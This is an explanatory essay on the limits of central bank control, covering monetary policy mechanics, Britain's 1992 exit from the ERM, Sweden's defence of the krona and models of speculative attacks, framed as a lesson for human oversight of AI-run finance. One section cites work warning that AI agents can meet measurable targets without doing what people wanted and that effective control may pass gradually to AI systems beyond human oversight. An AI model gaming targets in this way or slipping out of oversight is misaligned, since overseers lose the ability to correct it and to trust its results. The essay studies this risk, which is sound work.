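# When markets overpower central banks, and what this suggests about human control of AI-run finance

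## What a central bank controls and how it steers markets larger than itself

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rate, known as the policy rate. The United States has the Federal Reserve (the Fed), and Britain has the Bank of England. Central bank officials make few decisions, and they make them on a fixed calendar. On 16 September 2026, the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 12–0 to raise the policy rate (Federal Reserve, 2026). Six weeks later the committee left it at 3.75 to 4 percent, though two of the twelve members wanted a higher rate (Xinhua, *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections*, 2026).

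Those votes act on enormous markets. The Bank for International Settlements (2025), which central banks own jointly, counted $9.6 trillion a day in currency trading in April 2025 and another $7.9 trillion a day in interest rate derivatives, contracts whose value depends on interest rates. No central bank trades on anything like that scale, yet when one changes its policy rate, borrowing costs across the economy usually move with it. This influence sometimes fails, as it did in 1992, when currency traders forced the pound out of Europe's system of linked exchange rates despite the British authorities' efforts to keep it in.

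### The money that banks use to pay each other

Commercial banks create most of the money in circulation, and they do it by lending. A bank that grants a mortgage credits the borrower's account with a new deposit. The borrower then pays the seller of the house, who more likely than not banks somewhere else, and the lender now has to pay the seller's bank. It cannot do so with deposits of its own making. It pays with settlement balances, the deposits that banks hold at the central bank and use to pay one another. Bailey (2024), in *The importance of central bank reserves*, a lecture he gave as governor of the Bank of England, described the step: the central bank debits one commercial bank's account and credits the other's. (Central bankers usually call these balances "reserves", which invites confusion with foreign reserves, the foreign currency and gold that the authorities hold and cannot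 create.)

Only the central bank can create settlement balances, and it can create any amount by crediting a bank's account, either in exchange for a bond or as a loan against collateral. *Fiscal, Monetary and Macroprudential Regimes* (Tucker, 2022) describes a central bank that has not yet been given goals or rules as a machine for issuing the final settlement asset. This monopoly gives the central bank chokepoint authority, which is power over a large system that comes from controlling one point through which the system's activity must pass.

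A central bank's monopoly on the money it issues gives it influence only because banks need that money to settle payments. *Money creation in the modern economy* (Bank of England, 2014) traces the Bank's influence over other interest rates to the monopoly and this need together.

### How a change in the policy rate spreads

The US policy rate is a target range for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for unsecured overnight loans of settlement balances. The New York Fed's *The Federal Reserve and its Monetary Policy Implementation Framework* (2024) explains how the Fed keeps the rate inside that range. The Fed pays banks interest on the balances they leave with it, so a bank has little reason to lend to anyone else for less.

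If the Fed pays banks 4 percent on overnight deposits and someone offers to lend overnight at 3.5 percent, a bank can borrow $100 million, leave it at the Fed, and make about $1,400 by the next morning at almost no risk. Banks compete for these loans until the rate rises close to 4 percent. The lenders offering 3.5 percent are typically institutions that don't qualify for the Fed's interest, so the Fed runs a second scheme that takes their cash overnight at a posted rate. This scheme supports market rates even on days when nobody uses it, because lenders can turn down any worse offer. A third posted rate, at which the Fed lends to banks, acts as a ceiling on market rates.

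The change spreads from the overnight market as lenders compare what they could earn elsewhere. According to a Federal Reserve speech (2023), banks prefer to lend to customers or buy securities only when that earns more than the Fed pays them. When the Fed pays more, loans have to earn more, and banks also end up offering savers more because they compete for deposits.

Bonds respond mainly to expectations. A bond's yield is its annual return at its current price, and it rises when the price falls. For a ten-year government bond, roughly:

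ten-year yield ≈ average policy rate that investors expect over ten years + term premium

The yield on a ten-year bond reflects the average short-term rate investors expect over the decade, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money that long. If investors expect the central bank's committee to reverse a quarter-point rise after one year, the rise adds only 0.025 percentage points to that average. If they expect it to last the whole decade, it adds the full 0.25. What officials say about later votes can therefore matter more to the bond market than the vote they have just taken. When borrowing becomes more expensive, households and firms are discouraged from borrowing and spending, and inflation tends to ease.

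In older textbooks, the central bank raises the overnight rate by selling bonds, which drains settlement balances from the banks and makes them scarce. Friedman and Kuttner (2010), in *Implementation of Monetary Policy*, looked for this pattern and mostly did not find it. The Fed raised its target from 3 to 6 percent between early 1994 and early 1995, and they could discern no relationship between the increase and the quantity of balances. In a quarter to a third of the rate changes after 2000, the quantity moved in the direction opposite to the textbook pattern on the day of the change.

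They explain this by banks' expectations. Banks had to hold a certain average balance over a set period but could choose on which days to hold more. A bank that expects a higher rate tomorrow wants to hold more today, while balances are cheaper. Other banks want the same, so their bidding raises today's rate before the central bank has sold anything. The announced rate stays believable because the central bank is willing to lend or absorb balances if the market rate strays from it.

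Since then, balances have become plentiful, and the Fed now steers its rate mainly through the interest it pays on them, which lets it choose the rate and the quantity almost separately. In December 2025 it resumed buying securities to keep balances ample, and said at a press conference that the purchases were "completely separate from monetary policy", a remark quoted by the economist Darrell Duffie. The older evidence still shows that a central bank can move a market mostly by standing ready to trade. It can therefore use its power without trading much, but much of that power consists of other people's belief that it would follow through.

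### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to make a decision. The Fed's committee has formal control over the policy rate, so it did not have to persuade anyone before its September 2026 vote took effect. Effective control is the ability to achieve the intended result, which here is 2 percent inflation.

The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for that meeting illustrate how the Fed's control weakens the further a variable is from its policy rate. The federal funds rate, which the Fed controls most closely, had held steady relative to the interest it pays on settlement balances. Yields on two- to ten-year government bonds, over which it has less control, had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the previous meeting. Part of that rise reflected the expected path of policy and strong economic data, but market commentary also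 pointed to geopolitical tension, uncertainty about the Treasury's programme of buying back its own debt, and heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure. The Fed has the least control over inflation, which its staff put at 3.8 percent in the year to August. They attributed most of the increase over the previous year to tariffs, energy and input costs, and more expensive technology goods, none of which the committee sets.

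In late October the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since the September rate rise, "much as we would expect". The rise probably contributed, but his remark is not enough to separate its effect from everything else that was pushing up borrowing costs.

A central bank's formal control also has limits. In late July 2026, the United States and Japan jointly bought yen to support its price. The Fed's trading desk placed the American orders, but as the Treasury's agent and with the Treasury's money.

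### What a central bank can create and what it must hold

A simple balance sheet shows why a central bank can look all-powerful in one market and weak in another. *How Pegs Work*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, describes a central bank that has issued 1,000 of its own money, backed by 500 in domestic bonds and 500 in foreign reserves.

| | At the start | After buying 100 of domestic bonds | Or after selling 100 of foreign reserves |
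|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic bonds | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| Foreign reserves | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Own money issued | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 |

A central bank buys domestic bonds by crediting the seller's bank with new settlement balances of equal value. Inflation and the law limit how much it can buy, but the bookkeeping does not. Tucker is mostly concerned with the law. When a central bank buys government bonds, the state swaps one kind of debt for another. Buying private debt instead expands the state's balance sheet and changes the risks of its assets, which means unelected officials are making a decision that would normally belong to elected ones. Tucker considers central banks' latent capabilities "extraordinary", so he wants their remit to be narrow.

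The last column shows a currency defence. A peg is a promise to hold a currency at, or within a band around, a set exchange rate. Suppose foreign interest rates rise and people want to hold 10 percent less of the local currency, so they bring 100 of it to the central bank. To hold the peg, the bank must buy that 100 with foreign money, because creating more of its own would add to the surplus that is pushing the price down. The stock of money falls by 10 percent, but foreign reserves fall by 20 percent because they are only half of the bank's assets and absorb the whole reduction. Four more sales of the same size would exhaust the reserves. The textbook calls foreign reserves divided by money the backing ratio. Here it is 0.5, so the central bank can maintain the peg through a fall in demand for the currency of at most one half, unless the authorities can borrow foreign money.

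When the market is pushing the currency up instead of down, the central bank has to sell its own money, of which it has an endless supply.

### Why the question matters for AI

In an AI-run financial system, AI systems would make most trading, lending and payment decisions without human approval of each one. A common hope is that people can stay in charge of such a system, or of a whole economy like it, by keeping a few decisive powers while AI systems do the work, an arrangement roughly like central banking. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists these powers as defining goals, supervising automated action, interpreting exceptions, and stopping or correcting systems when necessary.

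*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement much less favorably. In its model, firms drift into a "sandwich" in which people state the intent, machines carry it out, and a shrinking layer of people answers for the outcome. This arrangement is fragile in the model because automating junior work removes the training people need to check the machines, and because AI agents can meet every measurable target without doing what anyone wanted.

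*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes effective control passing to AI systems through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. In both cases, officials could keep every legal power they have now and find that using it no longer changes much. Central banks are a useful comparison because they have long worked in this position, facing markets full of people whose job is to outguess them.

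### Five limits

When a central bank keeps its formal control and loses effective control, at least one of five limits has usually become binding.

1. Money it must hold. A central bank can't create foreign reserves, so a defence that spends them has an end date.

2. Damage it will accept. *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995), by the economists Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff, holds that rich countries' authorities easily have the resources to beat virtually any speculative attack, meaning mass selling in the expectation that the authority will stop defending a price. The trouble is the cost to the rest of the economy when markets doubt the authority's commitment. A central bank that buys back its own currency on a huge scale leaves banks short of settlement balances, and short-term interest rates soar. Fear for the government's finances, or for the banks, can stop it in the same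 way.

3. Time to decide. The Fed's committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, and in 2027 one of them will take no vote on rates. It can meet in between, but depositors can move faster than any committee. Bailey took the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender that collapsed in 2023, as evidence that social media and online banking had made runs both larger and quicker.

4. Understanding of the market. Officials can act on a market without knowing quite how it will respond. Friedman and Kuttner found that other short-term rates do follow the policy rate, and in the right direction, but they could not find the reshuffling of banks' loans and investments that was supposed to make this happen. An instrument can work for decades without a full explanation. The gap becomes dangerous when the market changes, or when traders understand the central bank's behaviour better than it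 understands theirs.

5. Ways round it. The policy rate has its grip because banks must settle in central bank money. If enough payments settled in something else, the central bank would keep its monopoly over a shrinking share of activity. Economists disagree about how close that is.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a central bank stopped defending its exchange rate because it ran out of foreign currency or because it could no longer tolerate the high interest rates. But if traders can tell in advance that a central bank will give up before its reserves run out, they don't need to exhaust them. They only need to keep selling the currency until the defence does more harm than the central bank will accept.

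## Sterling's exit from the Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992

Traders put the British government in that position in September 1992. The pound was then in the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), a system of linked pegs that the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had run since 1979. Each member promised to keep its currency within a band around agreed exchange rates with the others. The German mark, a strong currency from a country with low inflation, was the anchor.

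The Exchange Rate Mechanism normally let a currency move 2.25 percent either side of its agreed rate, or 6 percent for the Italian lira, according to Econlib's *Wednesday, Black and White*. Britain also took the 6 percent band when it joined in October 1990 at 2.95 marks to the pound, so the pound could trade between DM2.77 and DM3.13.

Central banks had a duty to trade when a currency reached the edge of its band. If the pound sank to DM2.77, the Bank of England had to buy any pounds offered at that price and pay in foreign currency, which it couldn't create. On paper the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, also had to buy pounds at that price, and it could create the marks to pay for them. Eichengreen and Naef (2021), in *Imported or Home Grown?*, compiled the daily trades of European central banks and found that in practice those with weak currencies did most of the buying.

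### Why Britain joined, and why German interest rates hurt

Britain joined the ERM to bring inflation down. Budd (2005), who was the Treasury's chief economic adviser during the crisis, describes the decision in *Black Wednesday* as in some sense an admission of failure. Governments had tried setting targets for the money supply, but in the early 1980s it grew twice as fast as planned while the economy was shrinking. In 1987 and 1988 they tried informally tracking the German mark, which required cutting interest rates during a boom. By October 1990 inflation was 10.9 percent, and the policy rate had been 15 percent for a year. Pegging sterling to the mark was meant to bring inflation down towards Germany's lower rate and leave British politicians less room to change their minds.

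In November 1985, Treasury officials warned the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, that buying pounds would be "of very limited use" if sterling came under pressure inside the mechanism, according to OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023).

Then Germany reunified. Its government let East Germans exchange their marks for West German ones at one to one, inflation rose, and the Bundesbank raised interest rates to contain it. Investors move money to where it earns more, so other members could not let their rates fall far behind Germany's without weakening their currencies. In October 1992 the British government also pointed to American rates, which it told Parliament were the lowest in 30 years (Hansard, 1992). Money was moving from the dollar to the mark, which strengthened the mark further against the pound. Eichengreen and Naef consider this dollar effect larger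 than the effect of the Bundesbank's rate rises.

Britain had too little demand while Germany had too much. British output fell by 1.4 percent in 1991, and unemployment rose from 1.7 million to 2.8 million over the two years of membership. The government cut the policy rate in steps from 15 to 10 percent, but in IPPR's *1992 and all that*, a former Treasury official recalls that the economy needed a much lower rate than membership allowed. Yet Budd points out that the rate was, if anything, too low for the peg. Britain had not matched a German increase in December 1991, and it cut again the following May. At 10 percent, the rate was too high for households and firms but too low to make pounds attractive to hold, and everyone in the currency market could see this.

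Money could also move more freely than before. Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993), in *The Unstable EMS*, divide the system's history at about 1990, when most members finished removing their controls on moving money abroad. Those controls had protected members' foreign reserves while they adjusted their exchange rates, which they did eleven times between 1979 and January 1987 before they stopped adjusting.

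### The weeks before

On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, the plan for a single European currency. France was to vote on 20 September. If the plan failed, governments would have much less reason to tolerate high interest rates to maintain their pegs.

In early September the British authorities borrowed $14.5 billion in foreign currency to defend the pound. At a meeting in Bath that weekend, the chancellor, Norman Lamont, pressed the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, to cut German interest rates. Schlesinger would say only that he saw no immediate need to raise them. Lamont told reporters that this was a firm promise, but Schlesinger soon made clear to other central bankers that it wasn't.

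The lira was the first currency to be devalued. The Bundesbank had spent over $4 billion supporting the lira on 3 and 4 September, but on 12 September it agreed with the German finance ministry to stop. The next day European officials announced what amounted to a 7 percent devaluation.

The Bank of England's dealers were not especially alarmed. Naef (2022), in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, draws on their daily reports, which describe sterling on 8 September as "uncomfortable but not under great pressure". He checks their impression with an index of pressure on each currency:

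pressure = fall in the exchange rate + interest rate gap with Germany + foreign currency spent in defence

The index measures each part against its own usual variation so that the parts can be added. On Monday 14 September the British index stood at 1.5, about its average for the previous twenty days. It rose to 2.5 on Tuesday and to about 50 on Wednesday.

### 16 September by the clock

Schlesinger gave an interview on the Tuesday to the German business paper *Handelsblatt* and the *Wall Street Journal*. He said that a wider adjustment of exchange rates would have worked better than the lira's devaluation alone, and that he couldn't rule out further pressure on currencies. A summary reached the news agencies by about 8 pm. The Bank of England contacted the Bundesbank and learned only that the story was "unauthorised". The pound traded below its floor overnight, before London opened on Wednesday.

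Between 8:00 and 8:30 am the Bank bought £325 million, and shortly afterwards another £300 million. It usually bought in secret, but these purchases were public. By 9 am it had spent more than £1 billion (about $1.8 billion), roughly 8 percent of the day's total. Naef takes these details from the dealers' report and from a note by William Allen, who ran the operation and wrote it up from memory four days later.

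The next step was to raise interest rates. In 1992 ministers made that decision and the Bank normally announced it at 9:45 am, but that morning it made no announcement at that time. The Conservatives had promised to help people buy homes and the country was in recession, so the government was very reluctant to make mortgages more expensive. The rise to 12 percent came at 11:00 am, and the selling continued. At 2:15 pm the government announced a further rise to 15 percent, to take effect the next day. The Bank then had to buy fewer pounds, but the pound stayed at its floor.

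Ministers tried to persuade the other governments to suspend the whole mechanism, but France, four days from its referendum, needed it to stay in place. At 4 pm the Bank told other central banks that Britain was leaving temporarily, and at about 7:30 Lamont told the public. If the Bank stopped buying sterling at four, it had spent nearly $3 billion an hour since nine that morning, and about $22 billion over the day. The 15 percent rate never took effect, and Lamont (2012) recalls that the 12 percent rate lasted only until the next day.

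The Bank had advised the government to leave sooner. The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn* reports that Treasury papers released in 2005 also suggest ministers would have done better to withdraw as soon as the crisis broke.

### What the defence cost

The Bank received pounds for the $22 billion, so it lost only the amount by which those pounds then fell in value. If it spent DM2.77 billion on £1 billion at the floor and the pound then dropped to DM2.50, buying the marks back would cost £1.108 billion, a loss of £108 million. At DM2.25, the loss would be £231 million. After the exit, sterling settled roughly between those two rates.

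The Treasury's official figure for the cost of defending the pound is £3.3 billion. According to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*, officials compared the actual value of the foreign reserves at later dates with what they would have been worth had the Bank not intervened on Black Wednesday or in the run-up to it. The choice of date matters because the pound kept moving. The Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) measures the loss at February 1994. The Treasury's *The cost of intervention* (2005) gives another estimate, $4.19 billion for the period from August 1992 to April 1993.

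It is harder to establish how close Britain came to running out of foreign currency, partly because the government hid the fall in its reserves. The Herald reported from papers in the National Archives that the Bank sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September. Net of borrowing, the foreign reserves fell from $18 billion to minus $16 billion, while the published figures showed a fall of only $2 billion. Officials hid part of the fall with swaps worth about $12.5 billion, in which they received foreign currency immediately and promised to return it later. The published total did not include the obligation to return it.

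By that count Britain had spent more than its entire foreign currency reserves. It had also shown that it could keep borrowing, so there was no fixed limit on how much it could spend defending the peg. But the borrowing was in marks or dollars, and would cost more in pounds to repay if the peg broke.

### Why five extra points did not stop the selling

A trader who expects the pound to fall can borrow pounds, sell them for marks and wait. Suppose she borrows £10 million for a week and sells it at the floor for DM27.7 million. If the pound drops to DM2.50, she buys back the £10 million for DM25 million and keeps DM2.7 million, worth a little over £1 million. If the peg holds, she buys the pounds back at about the price she sold them for and loses mainly the interest on the loan.

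Raising the policy rate from 10 to 15 percent makes her loan dearer by five percentage points a year. For one week that is:

5 percent ÷ 52 ≈ 0.1 percent

The increase would cost a trader less than £10,000 on £10 million, against a possible gain of more than £1 million. It would deter her only if she thought the chance of a devaluation that week was below about 1 percent. After the overnight news, probably very few traders thought it was that low.

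The table extends the calculation to much higher rates. It assumes a possible fall of 10 percent and ignores the interest she earns on the marks.

| Extra interest, annual rate | Cost for one night | Cost for one week | Chance of a fall within the week at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| 75 percent | 0.2 percent | 1.4 percent | 14 percent |
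| 500 percent | 1.4 percent | 9.6 percent | 96 percent |

To compensate investors for holding a currency they fear will be devalued by 10 percent within a week, a central bank needs an annual interest rate of around 500 percent. Sweden tried this on the Wednesday that sterling left the mechanism.

### Sweden's 500 percent

Sweden was outside the ERM. It had pegged the krona to a basket of European currencies on its own, with no promise of help from other central banks. When Finland gave up a similar peg on 8 September, money began to leave Sweden too. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, raised its marginal rate from 16 to 24 percent and then to 75. The Independent that month quoted a government spokesman as telling reporters, "The sky is the limit." On 16 September the Riksbank raised the rate to 500 percent.

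According to the Library of Congress (2022), the marginal rate applied to commercial banks' overnight borrowing from the Riksbank. The Riksbank's purchases of kronor drained the banks' settlement balances, and a bank that had to borrow more at the marginal rate would not lend kronor to a speculator for less. The Riksbank could therefore make borrowing more expensive for speculators it had no direct dealings with, because they borrowed their kronor from the banks.

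The same interest charge also falls on banks whose customers are not speculating. Nobody could expect Sweden to keep a 500 percent interest rate for long, because it was already in a banking crisis and property companies were going bankrupt. According to the Riksbank's *1992*, interest rates after inflation had risen from 1 or 2 percent in 1991 to occasionally more than 10 percent a year later.

Three days later the government and the opposition agreed on a package of budget measures, and the Riksbank cut the rate to 50 percent. After a second package it cut the rate to 24 percent, and by late autumn the rate was 11.5 percent. At that rate, betting against the krona for a week again cost about 0.2 percent. Money had never quite stopped leaving the country, and on 19 November Sweden let the krona float.

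Eichengreen and Naef put Sweden's net spending over the whole crisis at $57 billion, or 40 percent of the country's liquid liabilities, a broad measure of its money. The figure for Britain was 2.3 percent. Sweden also used interest rates much more aggressively than Britain, but gained only two months. This makes it harder to argue that Britain simply lacked nerve. A trader who believes that an extreme interest rate must soon come down can close her position, wait, and sell again when borrowing is cheaper.

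### Did the size of the market decide it?

The economist Alexis Stenfors spent the day as an intern on a bank's trading floor in Frankfurt. Writing for the University of Portsmouth, he calls it the day "the state fought the markets, and the markets won", and attributes the outcome partly to the size of the markets. Naef also starts with market size. In 1952 the Bank could still overpower the market, but by 1992 worldwide currency trading had reached $880 billion a day, about 40 times what the Bank spent.

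In 1992, the world's currency traders exchanged $22 billion about every 36 minutes. By April 2025 they were trading $9.6 trillion a day, or $22 billion in a little over three minutes. That daily turnover was nearly eleven times the 1992 figure, without adjusting for inflation, and 28 percent higher than three years earlier, according to the BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025).

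Foreign exchange turnover is a poor measure of the selling pressure a central bank faces. It counts trades in every currency and in both directions, including dealers passing the same position among themselves. On an ordinary day nearly all of it is unrelated to any peg. On 16 September the Bank had to buy the excess of pounds offered for sale over those others would buy at DM2.77. That excess can be small in a huge market, but it can become enormous within hours if owners of pounds come to expect a devaluation and nobody else wants to buy.

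France is the best test because it faced the same market in the same month. Naef finds that the Banque de France spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September, half as much again as the Bank of England had spent on its worst day. By the Treasury's fuller count for August and September, Britain spent slightly more than France defending its currency. French voters narrowly approved the treaty on 20 September, and a few days later traders switched from selling francs to buying them. Over the next 23 trading days the Banque de France recovered almost exactly what it had spent. It made a profit of about a billion francs because it sold francs for more than it had paid for them.

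So in 1992 a central bank could spend tens of billions of dollars against the market and keep its peg. But a strong commitment and German help preserved the franc's narrow band for less than a year. Traders attacked the franc again in July 1993, and European governments responded by widening the bands. Frankel (2009), in *What's in and out in Global money*, considers this the only reason France could stay in the mechanism.

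Bleaney (2017) attributes the frequent changes in pegged rates in the late twentieth century to the inflation of the time, rather than to a permanent effect of global finance. This suggests that market size was not the main factor, since pegs should then also have become steadily more fragile as markets grew.

### Reluctance, German help and one interview

Britain and France differed most visibly in how much they wanted to stay in the mechanism. French governments wanted the single currency. Britain had joined mainly to control inflation, and by September 1992 inflation was down to 3.6 percent, which removed much of the original reason for membership. Lamont stresses that, until the final day, Britain had only ever cut rates during its membership. A trader could reasonably infer from that record, and from the missed announcement at 9:45, that ministers would not hold a high rate for long.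 *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* uses Britain and Sweden in 1992 to illustrate this kind of doubt.

Germany also treated Britain and France differently. The Bundesbank could have bought pounds without limit, because it could create the marks to pay for them, but it never promised to. Naef finds one Bundesbank purchase of sterling, for £809 million on the day of sterling's exit, and the Bank of England paid for it. Buying pounds with new marks would have added to Germany's money supply while the Bundesbank was trying to reduce inflation. It was more willing to help France, without which there would have been no single currency. If Germany had supported Britain as much as it supported France, sterling might well have stayed in the mechanism despite Britain's hesitation.

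Naef gives most weight to Schlesinger's interview. To estimate what would have happened without it, he deletes the index of pressure on sterling after 15 September and has a statistical model fill in the next twelve days. The model uses the gap between British and German interest rates, the dollar-mark exchange rate, and the pressure on France, Italy, Portugal and Spain. It predicts substantial pressure on sterling, but far less than the actual spike. Naef concludes, with some caution, that Britain would not have left at that point without Schlesinger's remarks.

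The timing fits, since selling surged within hours of the story and nothing else notable happened overnight. The model is weaker evidence. It was fitted to data from earlier in 1992, when there was no run on the pound, so its failure to predict one is unsurprising. The index also counts Britain's response as part of the pressure. The day scores about 50 partly because the Bank spent $22 billion and the government announced two rate rises, and the score would have been lower if Britain had left the mechanism at 8 am.

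The interview probably explains why the pound fell on that particular Wednesday in mid-September. But two fairly bland remarks probably would not have moved traders so much if they had trusted Britain to raise rates and Germany to keep buying pounds. Schlesinger later said he regretted the remark, adding that the investor George Soros had already bet against the pound. Soros had come to expect its fall after talking to Schlesinger in Basel the week before.

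Budd, who lived through the crisis, finds it extremely difficult to say whether Britain could have stayed in. He doubts that avoiding an attack can be separated from surviving one, because traders decide whether to attack by asking whether the government will survive. From 1997 until at least his lecture in 2004, the pound traded at around DM2.95 with nobody defending it, which he offers as evidence against the view that it had simply been priced too high.

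The market's size still mattered because it let sellers offer the Bank of England $22 billion worth of pounds within a working day. That left ministers a few hours to settle an argument about mortgages and Europe that they had put off for two years.

### What Britain kept

The Bank of England lost control of the pound's price in marks. It still issued the money in which British banks settled their debts, so it could set short-term interest rates as firmly as before. After leaving the ERM, the government could choose those rates to suit Britain.

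After the exit, Britain cut interest rates to 7 percent by the end of 1992 and to 5.25 percent by February 1994. On 8 October 1992, three weeks after the exit, the chancellor, Norman Lamont, wrote to the chairman of Parliament's Treasury Committee that the government would now target inflation directly. The chancellor still set interest rates but now met the governor of the Bank of England every month to discuss them, and the Bank began publishing regular reports on inflation. In 1997 a new government gave a committee at the Bank the power to set rates. Sweden also adopted inflation targeting after it floated its currency.

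The results of leaving were better than almost anyone at the Treasury had expected. Budd remembers saying at a City of London lunch that summer that leaving would completely destroy Britain's credibility. Underlying inflation fell below 3.5 percent in January 1993 and stayed between 1.5 and 3.5 percent for more than a decade, while unemployment fell from nearly 3 million to around 800,000. He credits the ERM with part of this, because membership kept interest rates high long enough to bring inflation down. Derek Scott, a former adviser to Tony Blair, replied that the high rates themselves had brought inflation down, and had finished doing so well before September 1992. Budd concedes that Britain might have followed the same path on its own, but doubts that its politicians would have stuck to it.

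Eichengreen and Wyplosz also noticed that Britain had kept interest rates high for more than two years, then cut them as soon as it left the Exchange Rate Mechanism, with the same government, the same chancellor and no other obvious change in the economy. Traders had bet that Britain would prefer lower rates to a strong pound, and once their selling had broken the peg, Britain chose lower rates.

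## Why currency pegs break: three models of speculative attack

Britain left the ERM mainly because it did not want the interest rates that staying required. The earliest standard model of a speculative attack describes a different failure, in which a government prints money until it has no foreign reserves left. In *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, Krugman (1979) set out to explain a pattern he saw in many countries, in which foreign reserves decline gradually until traders suddenly buy all that remain, generally well before the reserves would have run out at that pace.

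### A government that prints money

Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a simpler version in 1984, which Krugman later called "much cleaner" than his own (*Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, 1999). The government covers its budget deficit by having the central bank create m units of money a month. People already hold as much money as they want, so they exchange the extra at the central bank for foreign currency at the pegged price. Foreign reserves start at R and fall by m a month, so at that pace they would last R/m months.

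They don't last that long, because people can see what follows. When the peg ends, the government keeps printing, so the currency loses value month after month and interest rates rise to make up for it. Money that earns no interest becomes expensive to hold, and people want less of it. The number a measures how strongly they respond to interest rates, expressed in months of printing: they want to cut their holdings by a × m. They can all do this at the old price only while the central bank is still selling foreign currency. The attack therefore comes when the remaining foreign reserves just equal the amount of money that people want to get rid of:

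R − mT = am, which gives T = R/m − a

If a central bank has 20 units of foreign reserves and prints 2 units of money a month, its reserves would last ten months at the normal pace. With an a of 3 months, the attack comes after seven months and takes the remaining 6 units at once.

To see why it has to be month 7, suppose people start with 100 units of money and a unit of foreign currency costs 1.00 at the peg. The third column of the table gives the shadow rate, which is what a unit of foreign currency would cost if traders bought all the remaining reserves that day and the currency then floated.

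| Month | Foreign reserves left | Shadow rate | Result of buying foreign currency at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.96 | 4 percent loss |
| 7 | 6 | 1.00 | no gain or loss |
| 9 | 2 | 1.04 | 4 percent gain |

No trader would join an attack in month 5, because the currency would rise afterwards and anyone who had sold it would lose money. An attack in month 9 would earn traders 4 percent overnight. Each would want to act slightly before the others, which moves the attack earlier until the profit disappears. Flood and Kramer (1996) used the same model to discuss an attack on the Greek drachma in May 1994.

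Doubling the foreign reserves to 40 delays the attack to month 17, and it still takes 6 units of reserves. Doubling the rate of money printing instead brings the attack forward to month 2, and it takes 12 units. Feenstra and Taylor's textbook states the general rule that the faster domestic credit grows, the sooner the peg collapses and the larger the final loss of reserves.

The formula includes the part of the country's own money that people would rather not hold once it starts losing value, but not the size of the world's currency market. Traders determine only when the collapse happens, because the deficit has already made it certain. If money could move more easily and a rose from 3 months to 5, the attack would come in month 5. But without printing there would be no attack, however large the market.

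*Currency Crisis Models* (Danielsson, 2013) presents Argentina as a classic case. From 1991 Argentina held the peso at one to the dollar, but it never got its public finances under control. It defaulted in December 2001 and gave up the peg the next month. By the end of 2002, a dollar cost about 3.4 pesos.

The model has a serious flaw. In the example, the 6 units that people hand in disappear from circulation, which is why the exchange rate doesn't jump. *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* (Flood, Garber and Kramer, 1995) points out that central banks usually replace the lost money, a practice called sterilisation. If the central bank in the example did that, 100 units would still be circulating after the attack, and the shadow rate would be 1.06 from the first day. Traders who knew this would attack immediately, so the model would imply that such a peg could never last a day. The paper concludes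 that the model cannot explain attacks such as the one that ended Mexico's peg in December 1994.

### Two traders and a peg that might survive

In Krugman's model, the peg is bound to fail. In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) asked whether traders could break a peg that would otherwise have lasted. His simplest example has two traders, each with 6 units of the local currency. Each can hold it or sell it to the central bank for foreign currency, and selling costs 1 unit. If the central bank runs out of foreign reserves, the price of foreign currency rises by half.

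| Foreign reserves | Neither sells | Only one sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 each | the seller loses 1 | each loses 1 |
| 6 | 0 each | the seller gains 2 | each gains 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 each | the seller loses 1 | each gains 1.5 |

With foreign reserves of 20, the traders cannot break the peg even together, because they have only 12 units to sell. Each would pay the cost of selling and gain nothing, so both hold.

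With foreign reserves of 6, either trader can break the peg alone. If only one sells the domestic currency, that trader buys 6 units of foreign currency, gains 3 when its price rises by half, and keeps 2 after costs. If both sell, each gets 3 units of foreign currency and makes 0.5 after costs. Selling is better whatever the other trader does, so both sell and the peg breaks.

With foreign reserves of 10, a trader who sells alone leaves the central bank with 4 units and the peg intact, and loses 1. If both traders sell, they get 5 units each, the peg breaks, and each makes a profit of 1.5. So each trader should sell if the other sells, and hold if the other holds. With the same reserves and the same government policy, the peg can last indefinitely or fall tomorrow. This kind of attack is called self-fulfilling because traders sell only because they expect others to, and their combined selling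 breaks the peg.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Chamley (2012) calls a fixed exchange rate an open invitation to a stag hunt, since speculators acting together have far more money than the central bank.

Market size matters more here than in Krugman's model. If each trader had 12 units instead of 6, foreign reserves of 20 would no longer make the peg safe, because the two traders together could exhaust them. A larger market can therefore make a safe peg vulnerable, but for an attack to happen, the traders would still have to expect each other to sell.

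### When the defence costs too much

Obstfeld thought that foreign reserves were only one limit on defending a peg, and not the main one in rich countries. In another of his models, the government can keep defending the peg but may prefer not to because doing so damages employment. Danielsson sets out a compact version by the economist Laurence Copeland, in which the government compares the harm from keeping the peg with the harm from breaking its promise.

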